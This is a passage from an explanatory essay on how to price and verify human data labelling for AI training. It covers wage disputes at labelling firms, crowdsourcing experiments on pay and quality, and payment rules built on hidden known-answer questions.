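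They also studied seven occasions when Turkopticon's servers failed, for an average of 10.5 hours. Badly rated employers were largely unaffected, probably because their workers had never consulted the ratings. Among employers with good ratings, little-known ones lost workers and well-known ones gained them. Ratings therefore matter most to an honest buyer who is new to the market.

### Pay disputes at AI data companies

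Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers, partly through Outlier, a platform for freelance labellers. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued the company in December 2024. He alleged that Scale recruited people at $25 to $40 an hour, then automatically cut or denied their pay when projects ran over a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

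Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. A court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who worked as Scale contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The case was mainly about whether Scale should have treated contributors as employees, so the settlement does not show how often the company refused to pay for usable work.

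Chloe Agape, a former Scale employee, sued the company in May 2025 with a similar claim about tasks that overran. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale the same day, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Scale replied that it works to ensure fair pay and would defend itself against inaccurate claims. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought a class action against Scale, filed another that month against Scale's competitor Surge AI, alleging unpaid training time and pay below the minimum wage.

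When a timer runs out, a labeller can lose pay without the buyer keeping the work. One Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch that the system scrapped an unfinished task, so the labeller lost the pay but the buyer may have gained no data. A worker in India described something closer to hold-up. After the worker had spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers and earned $20 to $30, Outlier suspended the account for a breach of policy and paid nothing. The company did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

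Handshake AI, another supplier of labels, suspended five contractors on OpenAI projects without warning and withheld thousands of dollars, according to Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*. The company cited discrepancies in credentials, work done outside the United States and tasks that took longer than its benchmarks. Two contractors have sued over unpaid wages. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* reports that some Mechanical Turk workers who train AI lost access to accounts holding money they had already earned.

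Some suspensions are probably justified. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade, conducted on Facebook, in European and American labelling accounts, whose owners split the pay with whoever does the tasks. A platform that discovers this has good reason to close the account. But it also saves money by withholding the unpaid balance, and a labeller who did nothing wrong has trouble proving it.

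Labels are almost impossible to recover once they have passed through a middleman. Appen, a data company, told journalists investigating complaints by Kenyan labellers that it deletes all data after delivery because the client owns the copyright, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen*. The client keeps its copy whatever happens between Appen and the labeller.

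Workers who are monitored are not always guaranteed pay in return, as oDesk's workers were. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe alleging that Scale AI's Outlier platform uses up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Researchers found that the records could be turned into a video of a whole work session. According to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026), regulators have not established any wrongdoing, and Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Such a record could help an honest labeller show that the work was real, but only if someone other than the buyer could examine it.

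### Remedies and their effect on worthless data

Escrow requires the buyer to deposit the payment with a third party before the work starts. This protects labellers from a buyer who disappears or runs out of money. It does not prevent false rejections if the buyer controls the deposit and gets it back after rejecting the work, as on Mechanical Turk. It also does not change how much reason a labeller has to be careful.

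A stricter form of escrow would give the deposit for rejected work to a charity. The buyer in the example would then pay $4 for every batch, accepted or rejected, and would gain nothing by lying. Labellers would still get nothing for worthless batches, so they would have the same reason to take care. The drawback is that the buyer would also pay for batches it rejected honestly, which would reduce its average gain from $4 to $2. Giving the money to the platform instead would be a mistake, because the platform would then profit from rejections.

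Paying for all completed work prevents false rejection, but it encourages people to supply worthless data. A labeller who is guaranteed $4 has no financial reason to make an effort, and people without the relevant skills will sign up too. The buyer can limit this by checking some batches and giving careless labellers no more work, or by adding a bonus for passing a test. Platforms rarely guarantee even basic pay. Only 4 of the 16 that researchers examined ensured the minimum wage, according to Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025).

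Published acceptance rules make it harder for a buyer to invent a reason not to pay after seeing the work. A rule might require a written explanation for each choice, or set a time limit that the labeller knows before starting. In the petition *Stop Outlier AI Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors*, workers ask for weaker protections, namely written reasons when an account closes and a fair appeal process. Rules deter worthless data only to the extent that they measure quality. If explanations must meet a minimum length, careless labellers will pad them, and a strict time limit gives everyone a reason to skim. If the buyer uses a test, it can publish the pass mark and keep the questions secret.

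A neutral judge could punish both false rejections and worthless work. RentACoder, a site for freelance programmers, held the buyer's payment in escrow and provided arbitrators for disputes, according to Chen. Nobody will pay a judge to examine every 20-cent task, but random checks would be cheaper. If a review costs $5 and a judge examines one rejection in a hundred, the average cost is 5 cents per rejection. A penalty of more than $20 for each false rejection the judge finds would then make cheating unprofitable, if the judge is accurate. Judging is easiest for work with a clear right answer. With preference labels, a judge may be unable to tell an unusual opinion from a random click.

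Some contracts make it harder to get an outside ruling on a dispute by barring people from bringing claims together, and a claim for $30 is seldom worth bringing alone. Scale's terms require people to bring disputes individually and to give up jury trials and class actions, according to ConductAtlas' *Scale AI Terms of Service*. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches corporations, describes a similar waiver at a platform used by Google.

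Employer ratings cost much less than judges, but they work only if enough labellers can see them. Suppose a task is worth $1 to an employer who promises to pay 80 cents, and the employer values each period's profit at 90% of the previous period's. If every worker accepts the job, the 20-cent profits are worth $2 in total. An employer who refuses to pay keeps $1 once and then loses the workers who know about it. Under a condition derived by Benson and colleagues, keeping the promise is worthwhile only if at least half of the workers can see the employer's record, through ratings or their own experience. If only 30% can, it is worthwhile only when the promised pay is 67 cents or less.

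Employer ratings discourage false rejections, but may lead employers to accept poor work to avoid bad reviews. Rating labellers too can counter this, as on oDesk, where both sides had public records. Employers can escape a bad rating by opening a new account. This was easy on Mechanical Turk until July 2014, when Amazon began requiring a legal name, an address and a tax or social security number. At Outlier, most labellers don't know which developer ordered their work, according to AlgorithmWatch, so they can rate the platform but cannot warn one another about a particular developer.

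## Deciding whether labelling work has a lemons problem

Employer ratings help labellers find honest buyers, but buyers also need to find good labellers. The best way to pay depends on why labels are bad. If good labellers refuse the price on offer, as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market, a higher price may bring them back. But if labellers accept the price and then rush the work, paying more may only make bad labels more expensive.

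### Nine weaker workers for one strong one

Ipeirotis (2011) argued in *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* that Mechanical Turk was a market for lemons. Many workers earned $1 an hour or less. Good workers had no way to show their quality before doing a task, so employers paid them the same as everyone else. A worker who had proved reliable to one employer had to start again at the low rate with the next.

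The argument depends on how much more a good worker is worth. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the employer asks several workers and takes the majority answer. If each of k workers (an odd number) is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(k, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i workers from k. When each worker is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, a majority of five 90% and a majority of nine 95%. An employer therefore needs nine of these workers to match one who is right 95% of the time. It would need 67 workers with 60% accuracy, or 269 with 55%. Ipeirotis concluded that a fair wage for the 95% worker would be about nine times that of the 75% worker.

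In practice, workers' errors are seldom independent, because an item that confuses one worker tends to confuse the others. Suppose that unclear instructions mislead all the weaker workers on 10% of the items, and that each of them is right 83% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 75% of the time overall, but a majority vote of nine is now right only 89% of the time, and adding more workers cannot raise that above 90%. One worker who understood the instructions would be worth more than any number who did not. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for finding good workers, although they make the ratio of nine unreliable.

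The ratio also depends on how the buyer uses the labels. A buyer who needs the right answer for every item has to collect nine weak workers' opinions on each. But a buyer who only wants to estimate the share of a large collection that is unsuitable for children can correct for the workers' error rate, if it knows that rate. When the true share is near half, the information in each label is proportional to (2q − 1)², which is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 75%, so one strong worker replaces only about three weak ones. Training a model is often closer to the second case, because the model pools many labels.

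### Records that one employer keeps to itself

Ipeirotis illustrated the effect on competition with two invented companies. One, PanosLabs, has used the market for years and knows which workers are good. Workers in the general pool are 80% accurate and earn $1 an hour, so an employer who wants 99% accuracy has to hire 13 of them per task, for a total of $13 an hour. PanosLabs pays $4 an hour to a single worker it knows to be 99% accurate, and saves about 70%.

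RotisLabs is new and has no such records. If it pays $1, it attracts the 80% workers and perhaps a few good newcomers, and its costs are $13 an hour. If it pays $4, it may attract some of the workers PanosLabs employs, but the 80% workers apply too. Since it can't tell the two groups apart, it still has to hire 13 people per task, and its costs rise to $52 an hour.

This is adverse selection, but unlike in Akerlof's spiral, the good workers stay in the market. Only a new employer faces a poor selection, because PanosLabs has already picked out the best people. The good workers also lose, because they earn $4 for work that would cost another employer $13. If their records were public, rival employers would bid for them, so PanosLabs has a strong reason to keep the records private.

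Mechanical Turk did have a shared record, the worker's approval rate, but it also depended on the employers. In the audit by Benson and colleagues, badly rated employers rejected more of the same diligent assistant's work than other employers did. Amazon also gave some workers a "Masters" status and charged employers 20% extra to hire them. Ipeirotis thought the fee was a bargain but the status was too crude a signal. Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, note that Amazon did not disclose how it chose the Masters. They also report that Crowdflower and SpeechInk, two companies that resold Mechanical Turk work, built their own reputation systems, much as PanosLabs would.

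A shared record is useful only if it stays with the person who earned it. AlgorithmWatch described a trade in labelling accounts, which lets one person work under another's record. A platform that publishes ratings therefore also has to check who is doing the work.

### Separating who accepts from how hard they work

A lemons problem can exist only if better labellers demand higher pay. Hassairi (2016) tested this in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages* with about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each task showed five images, and the worker wrote five tags for each and marked whether it was suitable for a general audience. Hassairi measured quality by how many of the five suitability marks matched the researchers' classification. The experiment ran for six days, and each day every worker got a new, randomly chosen rate between 5 and 50 cents per task.

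Because the rates changed, the effects of selection and incentives could be separated. The rate on a given day shows the effect of pay on effort, while the lowest rate at which a person ever worked stands in for that person's reservation price. Suppose two people are earning 40 cents today, but one also worked on a day that paid 10 cents, while the other never worked for less than 30. If the second does better work today, the cause is a difference between the people, not their pay.

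Both effects were positive, and selection was the stronger. *Essays on Labor Supply* (Hassairi, 2017) reports a later analysis, with coefficients of 0.195 for the reservation price and 0.086 for current pay. These are hard to interpret because they apply to the logarithm of pay. Workers got about 90% of the marks right on average. Doubling their pay raised this by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and a doubled reservation price was associated with a further 0.9 to 2.7 points. The higher figures overstate the improvement a buyer would see, because they come from a statistical model that assumes some workers with five marks out of five would have scored higher if the scale had allowed it. The thesis misreads the logarithm when it describes effort as responding more than proportionally to pay.

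The effects are too small to justify much higher pay. Even if doubling the price also doubled the average reservation price of the people who accepted it, accuracy would rise from 90% to between 91% and 94%. For three times the original price, a buyer could get three labels per item and reach 97% by majority vote, if the errors were independent. In Akerlof's market, by contrast, quality rises in step with the owner's reservation price.

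The evidence for selection also has weaknesses. Workers took part on fewer than two days on average, and for anyone who worked on only one day, the lowest accepted rate is that day's rate. Someone who would have worked for 5 cents but was offered 50 therefore counts as wanting 50. The main results also give most weight to the busiest workers, some of whom did nearly 300 tasks. When Hassairi counted each worker once, higher pay went with lower quality, and on workers' first tasks neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Hassairi attributes these results to changes as a person works that these analyses cannot capture, and suggests that generous pay might also attract people looking for a careless employer to cheat.

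The quality measure may also have captured differences of opinion. Each additional disagreeable image in a task lowered a worker's score by about a quarter of a correct mark, roughly eight times as much as doubling pay raised it. The researchers found these images by searching for subjects such as amputations, gangrene and larvae. A worker who thought a picture of larvae was fine for a general audience was marked wrong, however carefully they had looked at it.

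Finally, Hassairi deceived the workers. They did not know they were taking part in research, which kept them from changing their behaviour to please the researchers. Hassairi also told them that they would be paid only for satisfactory work, and that a certain share of submissions, averaging either 56% or 93%, had passed that day. In fact, Hassairi paid for every submission. Workers who came back on a later day could see this from their earnings, so they probably took the threat of not being paid less seriously. Hassairi thinks this may be why the stated approval rate had little effect on quality.

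### A contrary result from Malawi

Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, found no sign that better workers ask for higher pay. They hired people in 12 villages in Malawi to sort dried beans into eight categories. Each of the 689 participants stated the lowest rate they would accept, from 5 to 25 kwacha (about 3 to 17 US cents) for roughly 800 grams, and then drew a rate at random. Those who drew at least their stated minimum got the job at the rate they drew. As with the random prices for survey answers, people did best by stating their true minimum.

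Higher rates led people to sort more beans, but only because they worked harder. People with higher reservation prices were no more productive. An earlier version, *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, emphasised that men recruited at higher rates were less productive, but the 2017 version describes this effect as small and not very robust.

Guiteras and Jack also told a random half of the workers that someone would check their sorting. For each batch, a checker took a small handful from each of two randomly chosen categories. A worker with three or more errors in either handful had to correct the batch before getting another. The checked workers made fewer errors but sorted less. According to J-PAL's *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets in Malawi*, they took 0.7 days longer over a 50 kg bag, but a well-sorted bag could sell for up to 4,000 kwacha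 more than an unsorted one. The checked workers did not ask for higher pay in return for the stricter checks. Guiteras and Jack calculated that the employer would earn most by combining low rates with quality checks.

Hassairi objects that the Malawian workers knew they were in a study, met the researchers in person and could talk to one another. But workers on Mechanical Turk can talk to one another too. When Kingsley and colleagues posted a task there, nearly half of the 4,856 responses came from workers who had found it through online forums. A better objection, which Guiteras and Jack raise themselves, is that the men may have had other jobs that paid for different skills, so a man with a high reservation price need not be good at sorting beans.

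The Malawian study's measure of reservation prices is more convincing, because people stated their prices directly and had a reason to answer honestly. Its task also resembles labelling, since workers put items into categories and the employer checks a sample. But its workers had few other sources of income, so the result may not apply to people who can choose among several employers. Together, the two experiments suggest that selection on simple tasks is weak and that its direction depends on what other work is available.

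### When higher pay improves the work

Several experiments on Mechanical Turk found that higher pay did not improve quality. In one, higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that even the size of a bonus for good work did not affect quality by itself. But quality rose when the bonus increased between two similar tasks and fell when it decreased, so workers seem to have judged the bonus against the previous one.

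Kingsley and colleagues blame the design of the market. Employers set one price in advance for a whole batch of tasks, so a raise goes to good and bad workers alike. A tenth of the employers posted 98% to 99% of the tasks, which left workers with little choice, and workers had to search for jobs unpaid, so many ended up with tasks that did not suit them. This explanation is plausible, but Kingsley and colleagues had no similar market without these features for comparison and relied on economic theory to link the features to quality. Employers could also pay individual bonuses on Mechanical Turk, so paying everyone the same was partly the employers' choice.

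In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and asked 1,000 workers to find them. All the workers accepted the job at 50 cents, and some then learned that everyone in their group would get another dollar. Tripling their pay led them to find 1.3 more mistakes on average. The higher pay could not have attracted better workers, because they had already accepted the job.

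Ho and colleagues think the extra dollar helped, even though it did not depend on the quality of the work, because workers feared rejection and had more to lose when the pay was higher. To test this, they promised some workers that they would be paid if they found just one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. The earlier experiments may have found no effect because their tasks were easy, or because their instructions told workers how much work was enough.

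Workers in a second experiment, who compared 20 pairs of images, also did better work at $1.50 than at 50 cents. They knew the pay before accepting, but about the same number finished at each rate, so selection probably explains little of the difference.

Some work does not improve with effort. Ho and colleagues had 400 people transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Those on ordinary pay got 75% of the words right, and offering a dollar for accuracy made no difference. People who spent longer on the recordings did no better, whereas workers in the spelling task found 0.4 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. Before spending more on incentives, a buyer can run a small trial at a flat rate and check whether people who take longer do better work. If they do not, the buyer needs different people or a clearer task.

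### What a labeller gives up by selling

A labeller who refuses a low price keeps an hour of their time, whereas the owner of a good car keeps the car. The label doesn't exist yet, and would be of no use to the labeller if it did. Good labellers will therefore refuse a low price only if the hour is worth more to them elsewhere.

For simple tasks, the skills that make someone a good labeller may add little to their pay in other jobs, which would fit the weak selection in both experiments. A buyer of such labels can offer whatever price attracts enough people and spend the rest of the budget on checking the labels.

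Expert labelling is much closer to the used-car market. Suppose a developer wants lawyers to assess a model's legal advice. Real lawyers could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, while impostors could earn $20. At $60 an hour, only the impostors apply, and an auction would favour them too. The problem is real, since Handshake AI cited discrepancies in credentials when it suspended contractors on OpenAI projects. Raising the rate to $100 without checking credentials would attract both groups, so it is usually cheaper to verify a professional licence once and offer the higher rate only to those who have one.

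### Quality chosen after the price

In the running example, each contributor had either good data, which cost its owner $6, or worthless data, which cost $1. Most labellers can produce both kinds. Suppose anyone can label a batch carefully at a cost of $6, which makes it worth $10 to the buyer, or click through it at a cost of $1, which makes it worthless.

If the buyer pays $6 for every batch, a careful labeller makes nothing and a careless one makes $5. At $20, the careful labeller makes $14 and the careless one $19. The difference is $5 at any price, so a labeller who cares only about money is always careless. The $6 price that could work when quality was fixed might now get the buyer only worthless batches.

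A higher price helps only if careless work puts the payment at risk. Suppose the buyer detects a careless batch with probability d and refuses to pay for it, but always pays for careful work. Being careful is then at least as profitable if

d × price ≥ $5.

With an 80% chance of detection, a price of $6.25 is enough, and the buyer gains $3.75 per batch. With a 50% chance, the price would have to be $10, the full value of the batch. This would explain why a flat raise improved the work that Ho and colleagues bought, and why guaranteed payment made it worse. It also means a buyer can get careful work by paying more or by checking better, and should choose whichever costs less.

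Many people do careful work even when nobody checks. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, workers who could have stopped after finding one mistake went on to find several more. The calculation describes the workers a buyer has to guard against, but probably overstates how many there are.

### Judging a labeller by many small pieces of work

A buyer of labels can get hundreds of small pieces of work from the same person and check some of them at random, whereas a used-car buyer sees one car from a stranger and may never deal with that person again. Buying repeatedly from the same people and checking at random could let RotisLabs avoid having to choose between costs of $13 and $52 an hour.

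Suppose RotisLabs offers $4 an hour, checks each applicant's first 30 labels, and keeps those who get at least 29 right. About 96% of the workers who are 99% accurate would pass, but only 1% of those who are 80% accurate. If each label takes a minute, the trial costs $2 per applicant. If one applicant in ten is 99% accurate, RotisLabs spends about $20 to find one. That worker saves it $9 an hour compared with hiring 13 ordinary workers, so it recovers the $20 in a little over two hours of work.

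This calculation leaves out the cost of checking. In *A Framework for Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing*, Wang and Ipeirotis (2013) consider the case where checking an answer costs about as much as producing it. Checking would then double the cost of the trial to $40, which RotisLabs would still recover in less than five hours. The advantage of private records is therefore large for a buyer who needs a few hours of work and small for one who needs thousands. It is also larger in expert work, because the checker has to be another expert.

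A trial shows whether labellers can do the work, but they may start to skim once it ends, so the buyer has to keep checking a few labels without saying which. The prospect of more work also helps. Hassairi found that pay had no clear effect on the last task a person did, and a larger effect the more tasks they had left. This may partly reflect who chose to stay, but it fits the idea that people are more careful when they have future earnings to lose.

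This favours a short paid trial open to everyone, followed by a higher rate and steady work for those who do well. Ipeirotis similarly recommended finding the best workers quickly, paying them well and keeping them.

### When better labellers are cheaper

A better labeller may need less time for each good label, and so accept a lower price for it. In the model that Guiteras and Jack use, a worker's reservation price per unit is

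(value of the next best option + cost of effort) / units produced.

Skill tends to raise the number of units a worker completes, which lowers the worker's reservation price. Skill may also improve the worker's next best option, which raises the reservation price. The theory alone does not determine which effect is greater.

Suppose a skilled labeller produces 60 good labels an hour and could earn $18 an hour elsewhere, while a less skilled one produces 30 and could earn $12. Leaving effort aside, the skilled labeller needs at least 30 cents per label and the less skilled one needs at least 40. A buyer who offers 35 cents gets only the skilled labeller. If the skilled labeller could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, they would need at least 50 cents per label, and a buyer who offered 45 cents would get only the less skilled one.

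The form of payment can determine whether a buyer attracts skilled or less skilled labellers. With the original figures, a buyer who offers $15 an hour attracts only the less skilled labeller and pays 50 cents for each good label. A buyer who offers 35 cents per label saves money and attracts the skilled labeller, who earns $21 an hour.

Paying per label works only if the buyer can reject bad labels. Someone who clicks without reading might produce 600 labels an hour and would accept 2 cents for each. If the buyer pays 35 cents for every label, this person earns $210 an hour, far more than anyone who reads. A buyer who cannot check labels is safer paying by the hour, because workers then earn nothing extra for speed, although hourly pay doesn't reward care either.

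### Labels that do harm

The worst car in Akerlof's model is worth nothing, but a bad label can have negative value because it can undo the effect of good ones. Suppose a buyer has one labeller who is right 90% of the time, then adds two more and takes a majority vote. If both new labellers are also right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 97%. If one of them is right only 30% of the time, perhaps after misreading the instructions, accuracy falls to 86%, which is worse than using the first labeller alone.

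Harm of this kind makes a posted price riskier, and labels from an unknown source may not be worth having even if they are free. In the running example, a buyer who paid $6 for every contribution broke even when 60% of them were good. If each bad contribution also does $5 of damage, the buyer needs 73% to be good to break even. With 70% good, the average gain of $1 per contribution becomes a loss of 50 cents.

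A bad habit shared among labellers can reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose 30% of labellers always pick the longer of two replies, while the rest judge carefully and 60% of them prefer the shorter one. Only 42% of the labels then favour the shorter reply, so the model learns to favour the longer one, even though most careful labellers prefer the shorter.

The buyer has to keep bad labels out of training as well as refuse to pay for them, so checking labels before use makes sense even when the checks cost more than the refused payments save. Limiting how many labels one person can supply also helps, because it keeps one person's bad habit from spreading through the data. Payment by volume works against such a limit, because the people who skim produce the most labels.

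Some labellers who seem harmful are useful once the buyer understands their mistake. A person who is wrong on 90% of yes-or-no questions has probably swapped the two answers, and the buyer can swap them back. The least informative labeller on such questions is one who is right half the time.

### Skills that do not fit on one scale

Buyers in Akerlof's market would agree on which cars were good if they could see the quality, but labellers can be good at different things. Suppose one labeller is right on 95% of medical questions and 70% of programming questions, and another has the reverse scores. If the work is split evenly between the two subjects, both average 82.5%, and a platform that publishes one overall score would show them as equals. A buyer who assigns the work at random gets 82.5% accuracy, while one who gives each labeller their stronger subject gets 95% without paying more.

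A higher price would not sort these two labellers, because neither is better in general. The medical labeller's reservation price depends on what medical knowledge earns elsewhere, so it is no guide to their programming ability. This is one reason to set a separate price for each kind of work and let labellers choose among them, provided the buyer records accuracy separately for each kind. Without those records, labellers would choose whatever pays most.

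Even within one task, speed and accuracy can conflict, as they did for the bean sorters in Malawi. A developer who needs a rough filter for millions of images may prefer a fast labeller with 85% accuracy, while one building a test set may want a slow labeller with 99%. The developer should decide which it wants before setting the price, because paying per label attracts and rewards fast workers unless the developer also penalises errors. Preference labels may have no agreed measure of accuracy.

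## Testing labellers with known answers and paying by result

Many items to be labelled have an answer that nearly every careful reader would give. A buyer who already knows some of these answers can use them to choose labellers, check their work and decide what to pay.

### Entry tests

In the running example, a buyer who pays $6 for every contribution breaks even when 60% of them are good. Suppose that only half of applicants can do the work, and that labels from the others are worthless. If an entry test screened out a third of the poor applicants and none of the good ones, a pool of 30 good and 30 poor applicants would leave 30 good and 20 poor labellers, and the buyer would break even. If the test screened out two thirds of the poor applicants, 75% of the labellers would be good and the buyer would gain an average of $1.50 per contribution.

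Some good applicants fail tests too. If 3 of the 30 good applicants failed the first test, only 57% of the labellers would be good, and the buyer would lose about 26 cents per contribution. When half the applicants are good, the buyer avoids a loss only if good applicants are at least 1.5 times as likely to pass as poor ones. When only one in five is good, good applicants must be at least six times as likely to pass.

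A short test can achieve this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a study that recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and used four test questions to check that they understood the task. The researchers chose passages on which earlier labellers had agreed almost completely. In one, a speaker recalls that $100 for getting vaccinated "came in handy", and the correct label is support for incentives. If such a test had four two-option questions and required all four answers to be right, someone who guessed would pass 6% of the time, and someone who is right 95% of the time would pass 81%.

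However, few applicants guess on a test that decides whether they get the job, and they may start to skim once they are hired, as they may after a paid trial. An entry test also fails if one person passes it and another does the work, as happens with rented accounts.

### Known answers hidden in ordinary work

A buyer can check labellers after hiring them by hiding questions whose answers it already knows among the ordinary items. Suppose, as in the running example, that careful labelling costs the labeller $6 per label and guessing costs $1. A batch of 20 labels with two options each then costs $120 to do carefully and $20 to guess. The buyer knows three of the answers and pays for the batch only if the labeller gets all three right.

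A careful labeller who is right 95% of the time has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of passing. A guesser has a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance. At a price of $140, the careful labeller expects $120, which just covers the cost of the work. The guesser expects $17.50 and loses $2.50 on average. The price has to stay below $160, because guessing is profitable above that.

A labeller also loses by guessing only part of the batch. Someone who reads ten labels and guesses the other ten spends $70 and passes 38% of the time, so the expected payment is about $53. Guessing even one label saves $5 but reduces the expected payment by about $8.50.

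With only one known answer, a guesser passes half the time. At $126 a batch, a careful labeller would break even on average, while a guesser would make $43. Careful work becomes more profitable than guessing only at $222, which is more than the batch is worth. The table shows the lowest price that gets careful work with different numbers of known answers. The table assumes that each new label is worth $10 to the buyer, that the known answers are worth nothing because the buyer already has them, and that the buyer keeps the labels from batches that fail.

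| Known answers in a batch of 20 | Careful labeller passes | Guesser passes | Lowest price that gets careful work | Buyer's average gain per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | $222 | −$21 |
| 2 | 90% | 25% | $153 | $42 |
| 3 | 86% | 12.5% | $140 | $50 |
| 4 | 81% | 6% | $147 | $40 |
| 5 | 77% | 3% | $155 | $30 |

Three questions with known answers are best in this example. With fewer, the buyer has to pay more to discourage guessing, and each one beyond three takes the place of a question that could have produced a new label.

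### Careful labellers who fail by chance

One in seven carefully labelled batches fails this test, and the labeller then gets nothing for $120 of work. Over ten batches, a careful labeller has a 79% chance of failing at least once. The $140 price makes up for this on average, but people who need a steady income may refuse the job or ask for more.

If the price keeps guessers away, every batch that fails the test comes from a careful labeller, and its labels are nearly as good as any others. The buyer must still refuse to pay for these batches, or guessers would return. Labellers will find this hard to distinguish from cheating, because the buyer keeps good work without paying for it. To reassure them, the buyer can publish the pass mark and show labellers which known answers they missed, although it then cannot reuse those questions.

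A larger batch with a more lenient rule reduces these failures. Suppose the buyer puts six known answers in a batch of 40 and pays $248 if at least five are right. A careful labeller now fails only 3% of the time, guessing every label still loses money, and the average cost per label stays the same. But the lenient rule makes a little carelessness profitable. A labeller who guesses three of the 40 labels saves $15 and gives up about $12 in expected payment.

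### Letting labellers skip

Paying labellers for every answer gives even careful ones a reason to guess on hard items. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) let labellers skip items and design a payment rule that makes them use this option honestly. In one version, three questions whose answers are already known are hidden among the items. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of the three that the labeller gets right. Skipping one leaves the reward unchanged, and getting one wrong reduces it to zero.

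The buyer chooses a confidence level T, below which labellers should skip a question. Each right answer multiplies the reward by 1/T. For a labeller who is right with probability p, answering therefore multiplies the expected reward by p/T, which is more than 1 only if p is above T. Doubling the reward for each right answer corresponds to T = 50%, which suits questions with many possible answers. Two-option questions need a higher T, since a pure guess is right half the time.

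Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives labellers this incentive and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers to the known-answer questions are all wrong. If each question has two options, someone who guesses every answer earns, on average, the maximum payment divided by 2ᴳ, where G is the number of known-answer questions. Under a rule that adds up a separate reward for each question, the same person would earn half the maximum on average, for any G.

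The rule is weaker against people who skip everything. With T at 75% and three known answers, they would collect 42% of the maximum payment without reading anything. If the maximum were $140, they would get $59, so a buyer of expensive labels would have to limit the number of skips or use many more known answers.

In an early test on Mechanical Turk, 35 workers did each of nine tasks under each of three payment rules. One rule paid a fixed amount per right answer and didn't let workers skip questions. The other two were versions of the new rule. Workers who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. On the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes were usually more accurate too, and their error rate often fell by half or more. But the new rules changed both the options workers had and how they were paid, so the experiment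 cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Shah and Zhou also doubt that workers fully understood the payment rule after a few tasks.

### Choosing questions that labellers cannot spot

All these rules depend on keeping the known answers secret. A labeller who could recognise the three test questions in the batch of 20 would read only those and guess the other 17. This would cost $35 and bring in an expected $120, for a profit of $85. Buyers tend to reuse test questions, so labellers who compare their batches may spot them.

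Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out two criteria for known-answer questions in preference labelling. The answer should be nearly certain, and the question should look like the ordinary items. One of their examples of a pair that fails the first criterion is two competent short histories of the bed, because a labeller could read both carefully and prefer either one.

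To find suitable pairs, they use an existing reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, and keep the pairs with the most confident predictions. In most of the six datasets they tried, the top tenth of pairs by confidence had predictions that matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time. They suggest that experts then review the selected pairs, and that a buyer should have between a few tens and a hundred such questions.

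An experiment on Prolific tested whether it matters that known-answer questions are disguised. Ninety people each read nine prompts, with two replies to each, and chose the safer reply. Two of the nine were known-answer questions. For half of the participants, these looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line that told them which reply to choose, a common way of checking attention in surveys. Everyone was paid £1, and those who got both known-answer questions right received another 50p. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven questions.

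| Type of known-answer question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people which reply to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, as the theory predicts. But with 45 people in each group and seven questions per person, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the two gaps. The experiment measures how well the questions identify good labellers. It can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because all participants were offered the same one. The people who missed a known answer still got 81% of the other questions right, so a buyer who threw away all their work would lose many usable labels.

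Questions with nearly certain answers tend to be easy. They catch people who click at random, but someone who skims may get them right and still do poorly on close comparisons. A labeller who gives the questions to an AI would probably also do well on them. Showing labellers the same pair twice and checking whether their answers match doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Known answers can also keep people attentive when they review labels that an AI has already filled in. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes using them this way and calls them sentinel tasks.

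### Judging a random share of the work

Known-answer questions do not suit work such as written critiques or edits, where each piece is different and someone has to judge it after delivery. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* gives the example of a person who has $100 to reward about 500 edits to a Wikipedia page. Judging every edit properly could cost more than the edits are worth.

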